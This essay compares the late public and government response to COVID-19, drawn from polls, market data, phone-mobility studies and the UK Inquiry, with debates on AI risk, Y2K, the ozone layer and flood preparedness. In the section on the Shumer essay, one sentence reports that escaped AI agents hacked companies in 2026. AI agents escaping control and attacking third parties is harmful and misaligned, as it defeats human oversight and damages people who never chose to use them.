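| March 2–13 | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic (March 11) | 47% say the economy is getting better, and 13% name the virus as the country's top problem |
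| March 16 | The UK and US governments advise people to avoid social contact | US share prices fall 12% in a day |
| March 23 | The UK orders people to stay at home | US share prices reach their lowest point |
| April 1–14 | | 22% say the economy is getting better, and 45% name the virus as the top problem |

An independent panel that reviewed the international response found it "glaringly obvious" that February was a lost month, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. Part of the problem was that many governments did not realise the January declaration was the WHO's highest level of alert, according to The Conversation. The WHO's use of the word "pandemic" on March 11 got far more attention, though the word had no special standing in its regulations.

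Governments also had reasons to discount the WHO's emergency declaration in January. It was the sixth since 2009, after swine flu, polio, Zika and two Ebola outbreaks, and none of the first five had emptied the streets of London or New York. Only a week earlier, the WHO's own advisers had been split over whether to declare an emergency. The WHO's *Statement on the second meeting* (2020), in which they recommended one, could have left a minister who read it in full fairly calm, because it said that countries could still interrupt the spread and advised against restrictions on travel and trade.

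### What Americans told pollsters

In early February, 61% of respondents told Gallup that the economy was getting better, the largest share in any month between January 2018 and July 2026. Over the same three readings, the share who rated current economic conditions as excellent or good fell from 63% to 54% and then to 27%.

These figures measure only indirectly whether people took the virus seriously. Gallup asks whether the economy is improving now, so someone who in February expected a disaster in March could truthfully have answered "getting better", because unemployment was very low. The March reading also reflects bad news about both the virus and the stock market, since share prices were already falling steeply by then.

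In polls that asked about the virus itself, concern rose before behaviour changed. Gallup found that 36% of Americans were worried in February that they or a family member would be exposed to it, and 60% were in the first half of March. Yet Gallup also found that only 13% named it as the country's most important problem in March. By the first half of April 45% did, more than twice the share who named government and poor leadership, the next most common answer.

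By then, more people thought the virus was the country's biggest problem than were very worried about catching it. Gallup (2020) surveyed a random sample of 2,448 adults on April 10–12 and found that 57% were worried about getting ill, but only 12% were very worried. 17% were very worried about severe financial hardship. People could have the virus constantly in mind without fearing it, because it had closed their children's schools. The pattern for AI in 2026 is the reverse, with many people very concerned but hardly anyone naming it as the top problem.

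Even in the middle of March, few Americans expected a long crisis. Gallup reports that in a March 13–16 poll, 38% thought the disruption would start to improve within a few weeks and half thought it would take a few months, leaving roughly one in eight who expected it to take longer. Gallup also notes that in a survey from slightly earlier in the month, only 16% said the outbreak had disrupted their lives "a lot". The optimists were partly right, since the first wave of US deaths peaked in April. But someone who planned for a few difficult weeks would have made different decisions from someone who planned for two years.

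### When share prices fell

Even investors took more than three weeks to react to the WHO's declaration. The S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, rose by about 3% after the declaration to reach a record on February 19. It began to fall steeply on Monday, February 24, after Italy discovered a large cluster of cases and sealed off several towns over the weekend. By March 23 the index had fallen 34% from its record.

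*Feverish Stock Price Reactions to COVID-19* (Ramelli and Wagner, 2020) found that shares of American companies with close ties to China were already doing worse than others in late January. Investors seem to have expected the outbreak in China to interrupt the supply of parts, but they were slower to foresee that the disease would close restaurants in the United States.

Investors can also be somewhat worried while the market stays calm. If they had put the chance of a pandemic at one in 20, and thought it would take a third off share prices, the index should have fallen by less than 2%. It fell by about 3% in late January before recovering. The record high in February suggests that investors thought a global disaster was unlikely, but other news was also moving prices, so it is impossible to say how unlikely they thought it was.

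Stock prices then recovered well before the public mood did. On April 14, the last day of interviews for Gallup's 22% reading, the S&P 500 was 27% above its low three weeks earlier. By then, the Federal Reserve had promised to buy bonds without limit, and Congress had passed a relief package worth about $2 trillion. Share prices depend on interest rates and on company profits many years ahead, so they are a poor guide to how bad people expect the next few months to be.

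### Shop visits on either side of a state line

Phone records show when people stopped going out. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used data from about 45 million phones to count weekly visits to 2.25 million American businesses. Visits fell by about 60% between the first week of March and the week of April 12. Much of the fall came before most states and counties had ordered people to stay home.

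The timing alone doesn't show how much the orders mattered, because fear and orders both grew as the virus spread. The economists show that simply comparing visits in places and weeks with and without an order misleadingly suggests that the orders cut visits by about half.

They therefore compared businesses in the same commuting zone, an area within which people typically travel to work, that were under different rules. Moline and Rock Island, in Illinois, had a stay-at-home order. Davenport and Bettendorf, in Iowa, belong to the same urban area and never had one. People on both sides faced much the same outbreak and had probably seen the same news. In simplified form, the economists estimated

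log(visits) = store + (area × week) + β × order + γ × deaths

The first term accounts for how busy each shop normally is. The second covers everything that affected the whole commuting zone in a given week, including how frightened people there were. "Order" is 1 if the county had a stay-at-home order that week and 0 otherwise, and "deaths" is a measure of the county's COVID-19 deaths so far. They estimated β at −0.076, which means that an order reduced visits by about 7%. They therefore attribute about 7 points of the 60-point fall to the orders and most of the rest to people's own decisions. If people stayed away before the orders took effect, the orders would account for even less, because 7% of the remaining visits is only about three points.

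Several details suggest that people stayed away because they feared infection. Visits fell more where more people had died, even within one commuting zone. If that relationship held nationwide, rising deaths would account for about half of the fall. People also avoided crowds. The busiest fifth of businesses in each industry lost over 70% of their visits, while the quietest fifth lost about 45%. When governments lifted their orders, visits rose by only about 5%. Goolsbee and Syverson later found effects of about 8% when states ended their orders in the summer and about 9% when some brought restrictions back in the autumn.

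The rest of the fall was not entirely voluntary, because it includes trips that people didn't make because their employer had sent them home, their school had closed or the White House had told them to avoid gatherings. An order in Illinois may also have frightened shoppers in Iowa, and the comparison would miss that effect because visits would fall on both sides of the state line. Employment could also have responded differently from shop visits. Goolsbee and Syverson cite Gupta and colleagues, who attributed 60% of the fall in employment to state policies but could not rule out that employment had started falling before the policies began.

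Even with these reservations, the study makes it hard to argue that Americans stayed at home mainly because the law required it. They began staying at home days or weeks before most of their governments ordered it, but this was still more than a month after the WHO's warning.

### A lockdown without penalties

Japan is a useful check because its government could not fine or arrest anyone for going out. *Japan's voluntary lockdown* (Watanabe and Yabu, 2021) used records from about 78 million phones to estimate how many people left residential areas during the day. In Tokyo the number was 18% lower in March than in January, and 64% lower by April 26. The city had been under a state of emergency since April 7, but for residents this was only a request to stay in.

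Watanabe and Yabu wanted to separate the effect of the government's request from the effect of what people learned about the danger. Tochigi, about 100 km north of Tokyo, did not come under the emergency until April 16. For the nine days before that, people in both places had heard the announcement, but the government had made its request only to those in Tokyo. The difference in how much behavior changed in the two places is therefore an estimate of the effect of the request, and any change they shared is an estimate of the effect of the news.

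The request reduced outings by 8.5%, close to the American estimate for legally binding orders. Watanabe and Yabu attribute about a quarter of Tokyo's total fall to government requests and three quarters to information. Case numbers in a person's own prefecture seem to have been a small part of that information. A 1% rise in local infections reduced outings by 0.027%, so a hundredfold rise would have cut them by only about 12%. Government announcements seem to have mattered more. More people in Ibaraki stayed in as soon as the government declared the emergency on April 7, although the declaration did not yet cover Ibaraki and the prefecture had only about 3% as many infections as Tokyo.

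The Ibaraki result supports the suspicion that an order in Illinois could have kept some Iowans at home. The split between requests and information is also inexact. Tokyo residents may have found the emergency more alarming because it named their city, so some of the 8.5% may have been a response to information. The "information" share may also include other things that changed across Japan, such as companies telling staff to work from home.

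Chang and Yamamoto (2023), in *Intervention and information effects at the individual level during the COVID-19 pandemic*, reached a similar conclusion from a survey of Japanese households. They measured fear of infection and publicised deaths directly, and found that these changed people's precautions much more than official requests did. A study that Watanabe and Yabu cite compared Denmark, which restricted businesses and movement by law, with Sweden, which did not, and found no significant difference in the decline in economic activity.

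### Late, then all at once

People who responded so strongly to information didn't act in February partly because they could see very few cases. Britain had little capacity for testing, and it was clear only by March 13 that the true number of cases was several times higher than officials had estimated, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*. In a statement to the inquiry, the modeler Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London put the doubling time in mid-March at between 3.7 and 4.2 days. At about four days per doubling, officials who estimated a quarter of the true number of cases would have been eight days behind.

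Waiting for deaths puts people much further behind. Someone who dies of COVID-19 has typically been infected for about three weeks. At the rates Ferguson gives, a town that changed its habits only after its first death would have an outbreak 30 to 50 times larger than when that person was infected. Helen Clark, who co-chaired the independent panel, said some countries took more action only when their intensive care beds began to fill, according to the journalist Jason Gale.

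Official reassurance was another reason to carry on as usual. On February 25, Nancy Messonnier of the CDC warned Americans that the disruption to everyday life might be severe, but the same day Larry Kudlow, the president's economic adviser, said that the country had contained the virus "pretty close to airtight". The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* reports that British government scientists underestimated how fast the virus was spreading and at first advised against early restrictions. Someone who followed official advice in February could reasonably have done very little.

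The best-known reversal was in advice on masks. On February 29 the US surgeon general told the public to stop buying masks, saying that they did not protect ordinary people and that hospitals needed them. On April 3 the CDC recommended face coverings in public, after evidence that people without symptoms could pass on the virus. The change may have damaged trust in later advice, but it cannot explain why people acted late, because shop visits had already fallen nearly to their lowest point when it happened.

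People also waited for one another, as the students did in the smoke-filled room. Expert committees waited too, though for better reasons. Ferguson said that Britain's scientific advisers wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups before confirming a finding, and that this sometimes delayed important results. Requiring a second opinion is normally good practice, and a few days' delay does little harm when the question is whether a food additive is safe, but it can do serious harm when an epidemic is doubling every four days.

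Waiting for others could also explain why people changed so suddenly once they started. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a crowd in which each person joins once a certain number of others have. If one person in a crowd of 100 will start alone, a second will join after one other has, a third after two, and so on, everybody ends up taking part. But if the second person waits for two others, only the first ever acts. Two almost identical crowds can therefore behave very differently, and a single well-known example can set off a large crowd. Many people in the United States remember the evening of March 11, when the National Basketball Association suspended its season after a player tested positive and the actor Tom Hanks announced that he had the virus.

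But people who paid no attention to one another could have produced much the same pattern. Suppose the most cautious people in a city stay home once ten residents have died, and the least cautious wait until 160 have. Those thresholds are far apart, but deaths only have to double four times to go from 10 to 160. If they double every four days, everyone will be at home within 16 days of the tenth death. It would look as if people were copying one another, even though each person responded only to the number of deaths.

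The movement data can separate some of these explanations. They show that legal orders caused a small part of the fall in shop visits, and that local deaths kept people at home even when everything else in the area was the same. The other explanations are much harder to separate, because the basketball league's decision, the WHO's use of "pandemic", a crash in share prices and new government advice all came within a week and affected every county at once. No one measured in February how many people privately worried but stayed calm because their neighbours did. Growth bias probably contributed, since Lammers and colleagues found Americans underestimating the acceleration in late March, but their study began too late to show how much the bias had delayed people.

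Britain's second wave is a rough test of whether the delay came mainly from ignorance. By autumn 2020 the country had far better testing and knew much more about the virus, and experts had predicted a new wave for months. The UK government still did not impose a second lockdown in England until November 5. In the *Module 2 Report*, Hallett calls the repeated mistakes "inexcusable". Few visible cases and poor data may explain much of the delay in February, but ministers evidently also put off unpopular measures when they could see a new wave coming.

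### The cost of a week in Britain

Hallett's second report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published in November 2025, sums up the response of the UK's four governments as "too little, too late". All four knew by early 2020 that the virus would infect up to 80% of the population in a reasonable worst case. According to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*, the Cabinet did not meet during the February school holiday, and the prime minister, Boris Johnson, chaired no COBR meetings that month. The health department had misleadingly assured the rest of government that the country was well prepared.

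On March 16 the government advised people to isolate if ill and to avoid social contact, and on March 23 it ordered them to stay at home. Hallett concludes that the order should have come a week earlier. According to modelling by Ferguson's team, that would have reduced deaths in England in the first wave, up to July 1, by about 23,000, or 48%. She also thinks that if the advice of March 16 had come sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary. The Inquiry disagrees with those who think the lockdown was a mistake. It considers that the governments had no choice left by late March, and in *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025) the UK Covid-19 Inquiry blames them for having put themselves in that position.

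Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, academics who had long criticised lockdowns, soon attacked the estimate, arguing that the Inquiry had presented speculative modelling as settled fact, according to GB News' *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in Britain, made the narrower and more damaging criticism that the Inquiry's summary overstated the figure's certainty by saying modelling had "established" it. The regulator also confirmed with Ferguson that his team had modelled both the advice and the order a week earlier, on March 9 and March 16. The summary had attributed all 23,000 deaths to the timing of the order alone.

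*Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, the Inquiry's reply, agreed that "established" was too definitive. The main report says only that an earlier lockdown "could have" had this effect. The letter added that Hallett had relied on all the evidence and that her conclusion about timing, which the regulator had not questioned, still stood.

The second criticism matters more than the reply suggests. In the United States and Japan, news and official advice did more to keep people at home than compulsion did. If the same was true in Britain, bringing forward only the compulsory measures would have saved fewer lives, perhaps far fewer, than bringing forward the voluntary response as well. The 23,000 is better understood as an estimate of the deaths caused by the whole response coming a week late.

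The Inquiry's figure of 48% is plausible. With a doubling time of 3.7 to 4.2 days, infections would multiply by 3.2 to 3.7 in a week. If the whole response had come a week earlier and the epidemic had then followed the same course on a smaller scale, deaths would have been about 70% lower, a larger reduction than the Inquiry's. But both calculations assume that people would have been just as careful in an epidemic that had killed far fewer, and the American evidence suggests that they would not. Some of the people saved in April might have died in May unless the government had kept its measures in place for longer.

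### Places that moved in January

Taiwan acted before it had a confirmed case. On December 31, 2019, its officials started boarding planes from Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began, to check passengers for symptoms. Taiwan opened an emergency command centre on January 20, confirmed its first infection the next day, and soon banned the export of masks. *Response to COVID-19 in Taiwan* (2020), by Jason Wang, Chun Ng and Robert Brook, lists at least 124 measures taken by February 24. By the end of April, Taiwan had confirmed 429 cases and six deaths in a population of nearly 24 million.

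South Korea confirmed its first case on January 20, at almost the same time as the United States. A week later, with four known cases, health officials asked companies to develop tests, and approved the first on February 4. In late February, an outbreak in the city of Daegu pushed new cases as high as 900 a day. The country had tested more than 200,000 people by mid-March, and it brought the outbreak under control without a nationwide stay-at-home order. About 250 people had died by the end of April.

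Both places had learned from earlier coronaviruses. SARS killed dozens of people in Taiwan in 2003, and MERS killed 38 in South Korea in 2015. The South Korean government had reacted slowly to MERS, and voters were slow to forgive it. Afterwards the country changed its laws so that officials could approve tests within days and trace contacts using phone and bank card records. The earlier outbreaks left behind laws and laboratories, and also made it easy for officials and the public to picture what a new coronavirus might do. The laws and laboratories are probably easier for other countries to copy.

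Experience with SARS doesn't fully explain how countries responded to COVID-19. SARS also killed 44 people in Canada, nearly all of them in and around Toronto, yet Canada closed its schools and borders in mid-March 2020, much as the United States did. More than 8,000 Canadians had died of COVID-19 by the end of June. New Zealand had barely encountered SARS, but it went into a strict lockdown on March 25 with 205 cases and no deaths. It had advantages most countries lack, including a small population and no land borders. Its ministers had also seen Italian hospitals run out of beds by then, whereas Taiwan's ministers sent officials to meet planes before that happened.

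## How AI compares with pandemics and other hazards experts warned of

Taiwanese officials could judge a new coronavirus by what SARS had done. People who warn about AI have no past AI catastrophe to refer to, so they compare AI with other hazards, since 2020 often with COVID-19. The comparison proves little by itself, because any two hazards have something in common. It is more useful if it suggests why people act early or late, because researchers can then test that explanation against other cases.

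### Waiting for a fire alarm

One influential argument is older than the pandemic. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017) starts from the experiment in the smoke-filled room. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and by artificial general intelligence (AGI) he means roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. His argument has four premises:

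1. People in a smoky room hold back mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish, though they mistake this feeling for doubt about the fire.
2. A fire alarm gets them out by creating *common knowledge*. Everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving, even though an alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is.
3. No advance in AI short of AGI itself will have this effect, because specialists will always disagree about what the advance means.
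4. AGI may still seem decades away a few years before it arrives, even to the people building it.

Yudkowsky concludes that anyone who waits for a sign that everyone agrees on will start too late to help, so work on safety has to begin while people are still unsure.

Yudkowsky uses historical examples to support the fourth premise. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was 50 years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. But Yudkowsky picked inventors who were too pessimistic. He admits that other people have said "decades" and been right, so the examples show that such forecasts are unreliable but don't show that they are usually too late.

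His conclusion may not need that premise. When Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a remote possibility and explained that he meant about 10%, his colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it might kill you. Rabi thought the matter deserved attention even without a date or anyone's agreement.

Yudkowsky also suggests a test for people who think there is an even chance of AGI within some number of years but find this too uncertain to act on. They can imagine that everyone else gives the same odds and thinks it right to act on them. If acting then feels much easier, something other than uncertainty about AI was holding them back, because the odds are the same as before. The test is not conclusive, since other people's agreement would also be evidence that the estimate was right.

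Katja Grace (2021), who founded the research group AI Impacts, wrote the most thorough reply. She agrees that embarrassment makes groups too calm, but doubts that even real fire alarms fix this. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting among calm actors stayed put while an alarm rang. She thinks that when people do leave, they often do so because the alarm woke them, the noise is unbearable, or someone in authority will be angry if they stay.

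Grace argues that societies often respond to risks without a clear moment of alarm. Biologists agreed on limits for early genetic engineering in 1975 after a few had voiced concern and others had objected almost until the agreement was reached. Concern about the ozone layer also grew gradually. She concludes that people should keep weighing the evidence about AI, bearing in mind that those around them are probably hiding some of their worry. The lack of an alarm is not in itself a reason to act now.

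A reader commenting on *Beyond fire alarms*, a copy of Grace's essay posted on the forum LessWrong, called COVID-19 an obvious counterexample because gradual discussion had not prepared the world for it. The events of 2020 partly support both Grace and the reader. Most people changed their behaviour without being ordered to, as Grace would expect, but they did so late and within days of one another, around the time of some very public events on March 11.

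The evidence from AI since 2017 is similarly mixed. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* lists feats that people had proposed as signs of imminent AGI, such as winning at Go, passing a Turing test and creating art. AI has now done them all, and Yudkowsky was right that this would not produce agreement that AGI is close. Yet public concern has risen a good deal since 2021 without an alarm, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies have signed a letter that they might once have been embarrassed to sign. Grace seems to be right about concern, but Yudkowsky may still be right about preparation, which has grown much less.

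Grace's account of real alarms also contains a practical suggestion. A university's rule that everyone must leave when the bell rings is easy to obey because somebody wrote it calmly, long before any fire, and nobody who follows it looks frightened. Governments could likewise decide in advance which AI test results would trigger which restrictions. They would still have to agree on the rule, but perhaps that would be easier before a scare than during one.

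### Slow progress and the lessons of 2020

Many AI researchers hoped that gradual progress would make a fire alarm unnecessary by giving people time to adapt. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), by the DeepMind safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, challenged this hope only months after the virus appeared. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. Krakovna uses a definition from the researcher Paul Christiano, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than current growth, since world output now takes more than 20 years to double, and doubling in four would require growth of about 19% a year.

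Krakovna lists three advantages that a slow AI takeoff is supposed to offer: institutions could learn from problems with weaker AI, respond to warning signs, and agree in time that there was a serious problem. She argues that COVID-19 offered the same advantages and that most institutions wasted them. They had seen SARS but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western governments had at least a month's warning from China but mostly failed to stock up on protective equipment. Some people were still calling the virus overblown in March. Krakovna concludes that a slow takeoff will not go well by default unless institutions improve, and may not be much safer than a fast one.

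The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that COVID-19 had created problems nobody had faced before, such as a worldwide shortage of masks, whereas the causes of misbehaviour in AI should be familiar by the time it becomes dangerous. Others replied that governments had also failed at problems they understood well, and Shah accepted that this weakened his point. He still argued that people can choose not to release a dangerous AI system, a choice they did not have with the pandemic. He also noted that institutions took only about two months to act in 2020, which would be quick enough if they have years to respond to AI.

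Whether that last objection is reassuring depends on what made institutions act. If they needed two months to hold meetings and pass laws, they should be able to do the same for AI with time to spare. But in 2020 many waited until they could see the damage, and visible damage depends on how many times a problem has doubled. At one doubling every four days, two months is 15 doublings. METR's time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months by late 2026, so 15 doublings would take four and a half years. A time horizon measures ability, not harm, so this doesn't forecast when governments will respond. But it shows that a slower hazard won't necessarily lead to an earlier response, because the damage that prompts people to act also arrives more slowly.

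Other writers are more hopeful about gradual progress. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* cautiously concludes that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well, though not clearly safer in every respect. When Krakovna reviewed her post after the Omicron variant appeared, she still endorsed its main claims and added new examples of failure, such as Britain's delay in locking down against the Alpha variant before Christmas 2020. But she thought governments had generally reacted faster to Omicron than to the original virus. If so, institutions can improve with practice, at least on a threat they have just faced.

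### "Think back to February 2020"

The comparison reached a mass audience on social media in February 2026. Matt Shumer's *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), which Fortune published in shortened form, opens by asking readers to remember the weeks when only a few people were talking about a virus overseas. Shumer, the head of a small AI company, thought AI was at the same stage and would matter much more than COVID-19. The essay had nearly 50 million views when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus responded to it, though a view on social media doesn't show that someone read the whole essay.

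Shumer's main premise is his own experience of describing an app in plain English, leaving his computer for four hours and returning to finished work that is better than his own. He also argues that AI is improving at all mental work at once, so law, finance, medicine and other office jobs will follow software, within one to five years according to the people building AI. He adds that most people do not realise this because they have tried only free or outdated versions. He concludes that they should prepare now by using the best models for an hour a day, saving money, avoiding debts that depend on their present income, and rethinking what they tell their children about careers.

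Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called the essay "weaponized hype". He pointed out that Shumer gave no data on how often the finished apps contained errors, and cited METR's time horizons without mentioning that they require success only half the time. He also noted that Shumer had left out a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had actually made them 19% slower. Newer models are far more capable, and the trend Shumer cited has since accelerated, but the experiment is still a good reason not to treat one enthusiast's account of his own work as a measurement.

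Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, made two objections to the analogy itself. One is that COVID-19 cases did not keep growing exponentially, because the virus could infect only so many people. Their growth was closer to a *logistic curve*, which starts out exponential and levels off at a limit. In the standard version, the growth rate at any moment is

growth rate = r × (1 − N/K)

where r is the initial rate, N is the current number and K is the limit. When N is 1% of K, growth is still at 99% of its initial rate, so an early observer can barely distinguish a logistic curve from an exponential one. The objection is correct, but it helps only someone who knows roughly where the limit is. For a virus, K cannot exceed the number of people. Nobody knows the equivalent for AI.

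Coogan's other objection, which is more useful for someone making plans, is that AI will affect some jobs long before others, whereas anyone could catch the virus. He doubts that hearing about coding agents would help a friend who is a teacher, or a surgeon whose patients still want a person to operate. For them, February 2026 was not the time for a drastic change. The warning was most urgent for people like a student about to study computer science.

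Pavón argues in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that the virus spread regardless of institutions, whereas AI has to pass through markets, regulation, liability rules and companies' purchasing departments. This argument fits what happened to jobs in 2026, when far fewer employers reported cuts than had expected them. It fits security much less well, because in July OpenAI's escaped agents hacked companies that had not chosen to buy them.

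Shumer's timeline also fits poorly with his analogy. Much of the essay's force comes from the memory of the world changing in about three weeks, but he expected AI's effects on jobs to take one to five years. A month was enough to test a warning about the pandemic in February 2020, but a reader who saw ordinary life going on in March 2026 would have learned almost nothing about whether Shumer was right.

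Chilson and Frazier (2026), in a reply that Fortune also published, object to the fear that the comparison creates. They see AI as a tool that people direct, citing, for example, a father who used it to research his son's fatal illness and find experts who could help. They accuse Shumer of telling people to become preppers instead of creators. But his main advice was to use AI more, which they also want, and saving money is sensible even if nothing happens. The two sides disagree mostly about whether frightening people makes them adapt or demand restrictions.

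### The year 2000 bug

People acted on the year 2000 computer bug before it caused damage. Early programmers stored years as two digits to save memory, so 1965 became 65. In 2000, a computer might subtract 65 from 00 and calculate a 35-year-old's age as minus 65. The programmer Robert Bemer warned about this in print in 1971, but most of the repair work took place in the late 1990s. Estimates of the worldwide cost ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion, and the US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion.

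Leaving the Year 2000 repairs so late was less reckless than it sounds, because many of the programs of 1971 would be gone by 1999. Managers also knew the exact deadline and could count back from it. A bank that needed two years for testing had to start by the end of 1997. The repair was tedious but well understood. Programmers either expanded the year to four digits or used a cheaper method, telling the computer to treat low numbers such as 00 to 19 as belonging to the 2000s. Some systems that used this cut-off failed in 2020.

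Organisations also had a direct reason to pay to fix the Y2K bug, since a company that ignored it risked failing to bill its customers. A few early failures also gave doubters evidence of the problem. In 1997 a grocery shop in Michigan sued the supplier of its cash registers, which crashed when customers used credit cards that expired in 2000.

Very little went wrong on the night. A US spy-satellite system temporarily could not process images, and a computer in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong Down's syndrome test results. People have argued ever since over whether the repairs worked or the danger was exaggerated. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending was wasted. Countries such as Italy and Russia had done far less than the United States, Britain or Australia, and many small businesses had done nothing, yet few of them had serious trouble. They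 could fix most faults cheaply as they appeared.

Defenders of the spending reply that latecomers depended less on computers and used software that American companies had already corrected. Testers had also found faults that would have stopped important systems, so the bug was real. Both sides could be right about different organisations. A shop can reasonably wait for its till to print the wrong date before fixing it, but waiting for a failure is a poor policy for an air traffic control centre. A fair test would compare similar organisations that spent different amounts, but it is hard to tell which were unprepared without knowing what each had bought from suppliers that had already fixed their products.

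Many people now remember the Y2K bug as a hoax because the effort to fix it succeeded. This suggests that people who prevent a disaster may get less credit than those who clean up after one.

### The ozone layer

The ozone layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were rising into this layer and releasing chlorine that destroyed it. The US National Academy of Sciences supported the idea in 1976, and two years later the government banned most CFC sprays. Interest then faded, much as Downs's theory would predict, and world CFC production was growing again by the mid-1980s.

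In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling by about 40% each spring. Countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The discovery of the ozone hole surely added urgency, but scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it, and the negotiators deliberately left the hole out of their reasoning. They relied instead on a forecast of harm elsewhere, which almost nobody had yet suffered.

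It helped that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and that the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont had fought regulation for years, and had cut back its research on substitutes because customers would not buy a more expensive gas unless forced to. In 1986 it began to support international limits. It preferred these to an American law because they would also bind its foreign competitors, and it was well placed to sell the replacements. Only some substitutes were available when governments committed to limits, and the treaty helped create the market that led companies to develop the rest.

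Acting was also in each large country's own interest. According to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the US government estimated at the time that acting would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly from skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century. It estimated a benefit of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country joined. These estimates may be far off, but the benefit would exceed the cost even after a large correction.

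The first treaty was too weak to solve the problem. Negotiators expected to revise it as the evidence improved, and by 1992 they had agreed that rich countries would stop making CFCs by 1996. They gave poorer countries more time and, later, money. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which discouraged countries from staying out. Scientists now expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

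### Votes and insurance after floods

Experience with a hazard does not guarantee preparation for it. Floods and storms cause damage every year, yet between 1985 and 2004 the US federal government spent an average of $195 million a year preparing for natural disasters, compared with $3.05 billion a year on relief afterward (Healy and Malhotra, 2009, *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*).

They estimated how the vote for the president's party in a county changed with each kind of spending, allowing for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points, or one vote for every $27,000 spent. They detected no gain from preparedness spending. Voters rewarded relief that the government paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops, but not shared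 benefits such as clearing debris.

Healy and Malhotra then estimated the value of preparedness. They found that spending 1% more on it over two presidential terms reduced damage in the next term by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per election cycle, so the extra $6.7 million in spending saved about $49.4 million, or $7.37 per dollar. The protection also lasts beyond one cycle. After allowing for its decline over time and discounting later savings, they valued each dollar of preparedness at about $15.

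The well-known $15 figure is imprecise. The margin of error on the 0.105% alone would put the true figure anywhere from about $3 to $27. The $15 is also an average, so if the government had already chosen the best projects, the next dollar would have saved less. But even saving $3 for every dollar spent would be an excellent return, and the government was not pursuing it.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) argues that voters do want prevention. In two large online surveys, most Americans favoured spending more on it even if this meant higher taxes or less relief, and they preferred hypothetical candidates who supported it. In real referendums, measures to prevent disasters passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters fail to reward presidents for prevention because they never hear about it. Research described in the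 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* found that state legislators underestimate how much their voters care about preparedness.

The two sets of findings can be reconciled. Voters see prevention mentioned in a survey or on a ballot paper, but in a presidential election they have to think of it themselves, and a flood that a levee prevented doesn't make the news. This is again the difference between concern and salience. It suggests that the large majorities who tell pollsters they want AI companies to meet safety standards are sincere, but that a politician who imposes such standards should not expect to win many votes for it.

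Households behave similarly with their own money. In the 1990s, only 20–27% of households in high-risk flood areas had flood insurance. Justin Gallagher (2014) found that take-up in flooded communities across the United States rose by about 9%, then fell back to its old level within about nine years. If a quarter of households had been insured, that increase would bring the share to only about 27%. Take-up rose about a third as much in nearby communities that had not flooded but watched the same television stations, so seeing a flood on the local news had some effect.

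Flood risk hardly changes from one year to the next, so a change in the danger doesn't explain the rise or the decline. Gallagher found that the pattern fits people who learn from experience but forget it, or who have moved in too recently to know about earlier floods. One more flood would barely change the estimate of someone with a century of local records, but it would alarm someone who relies mostly on the past few years, and each dry year afterward would reassure them.

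### Comparing the hazards

| | AI | COVID-19 | Year 2000 bug | Ozone layer | US floods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among experts | Wide on some harms, little on extinction or dates | Wide on the danger by February 2020, less on what to do | Wide on the fault, less on how bad it would be | Disputed in 1974, much wider by 1987 | Wide |
| Clear deadline | No | No | January 1, 2000 | No | No |
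| Visible early damage | Some hacking, possibly fewer junior jobs | Wuhan, then Italy | A few failures | The Antarctic hole, cause unproven in 1987 | Every year, but usually somewhere else |
| Known remedy | Partial and disputed | Testing, isolation and distancing, with vaccines later | Yes | Yes, once substitutes were ready | Insurance, levees, building elsewhere |
| Who must act | A few companies and governments to slow it, almost everyone to adapt | Almost everyone | Each organisation with faulty software | A few producers and their governments | Households and governments |
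| Who gains from delay | AI companies, investors and many users | Businesses that stay open, leaders avoiding unpopular measures | Managers with other uses for the money | CFC makers, until they could sell substitutes | Builders, households saving on premiums, politicians |
| Large action before the main damage | Not yet | In a few places | Yes | Yes | Rarely |

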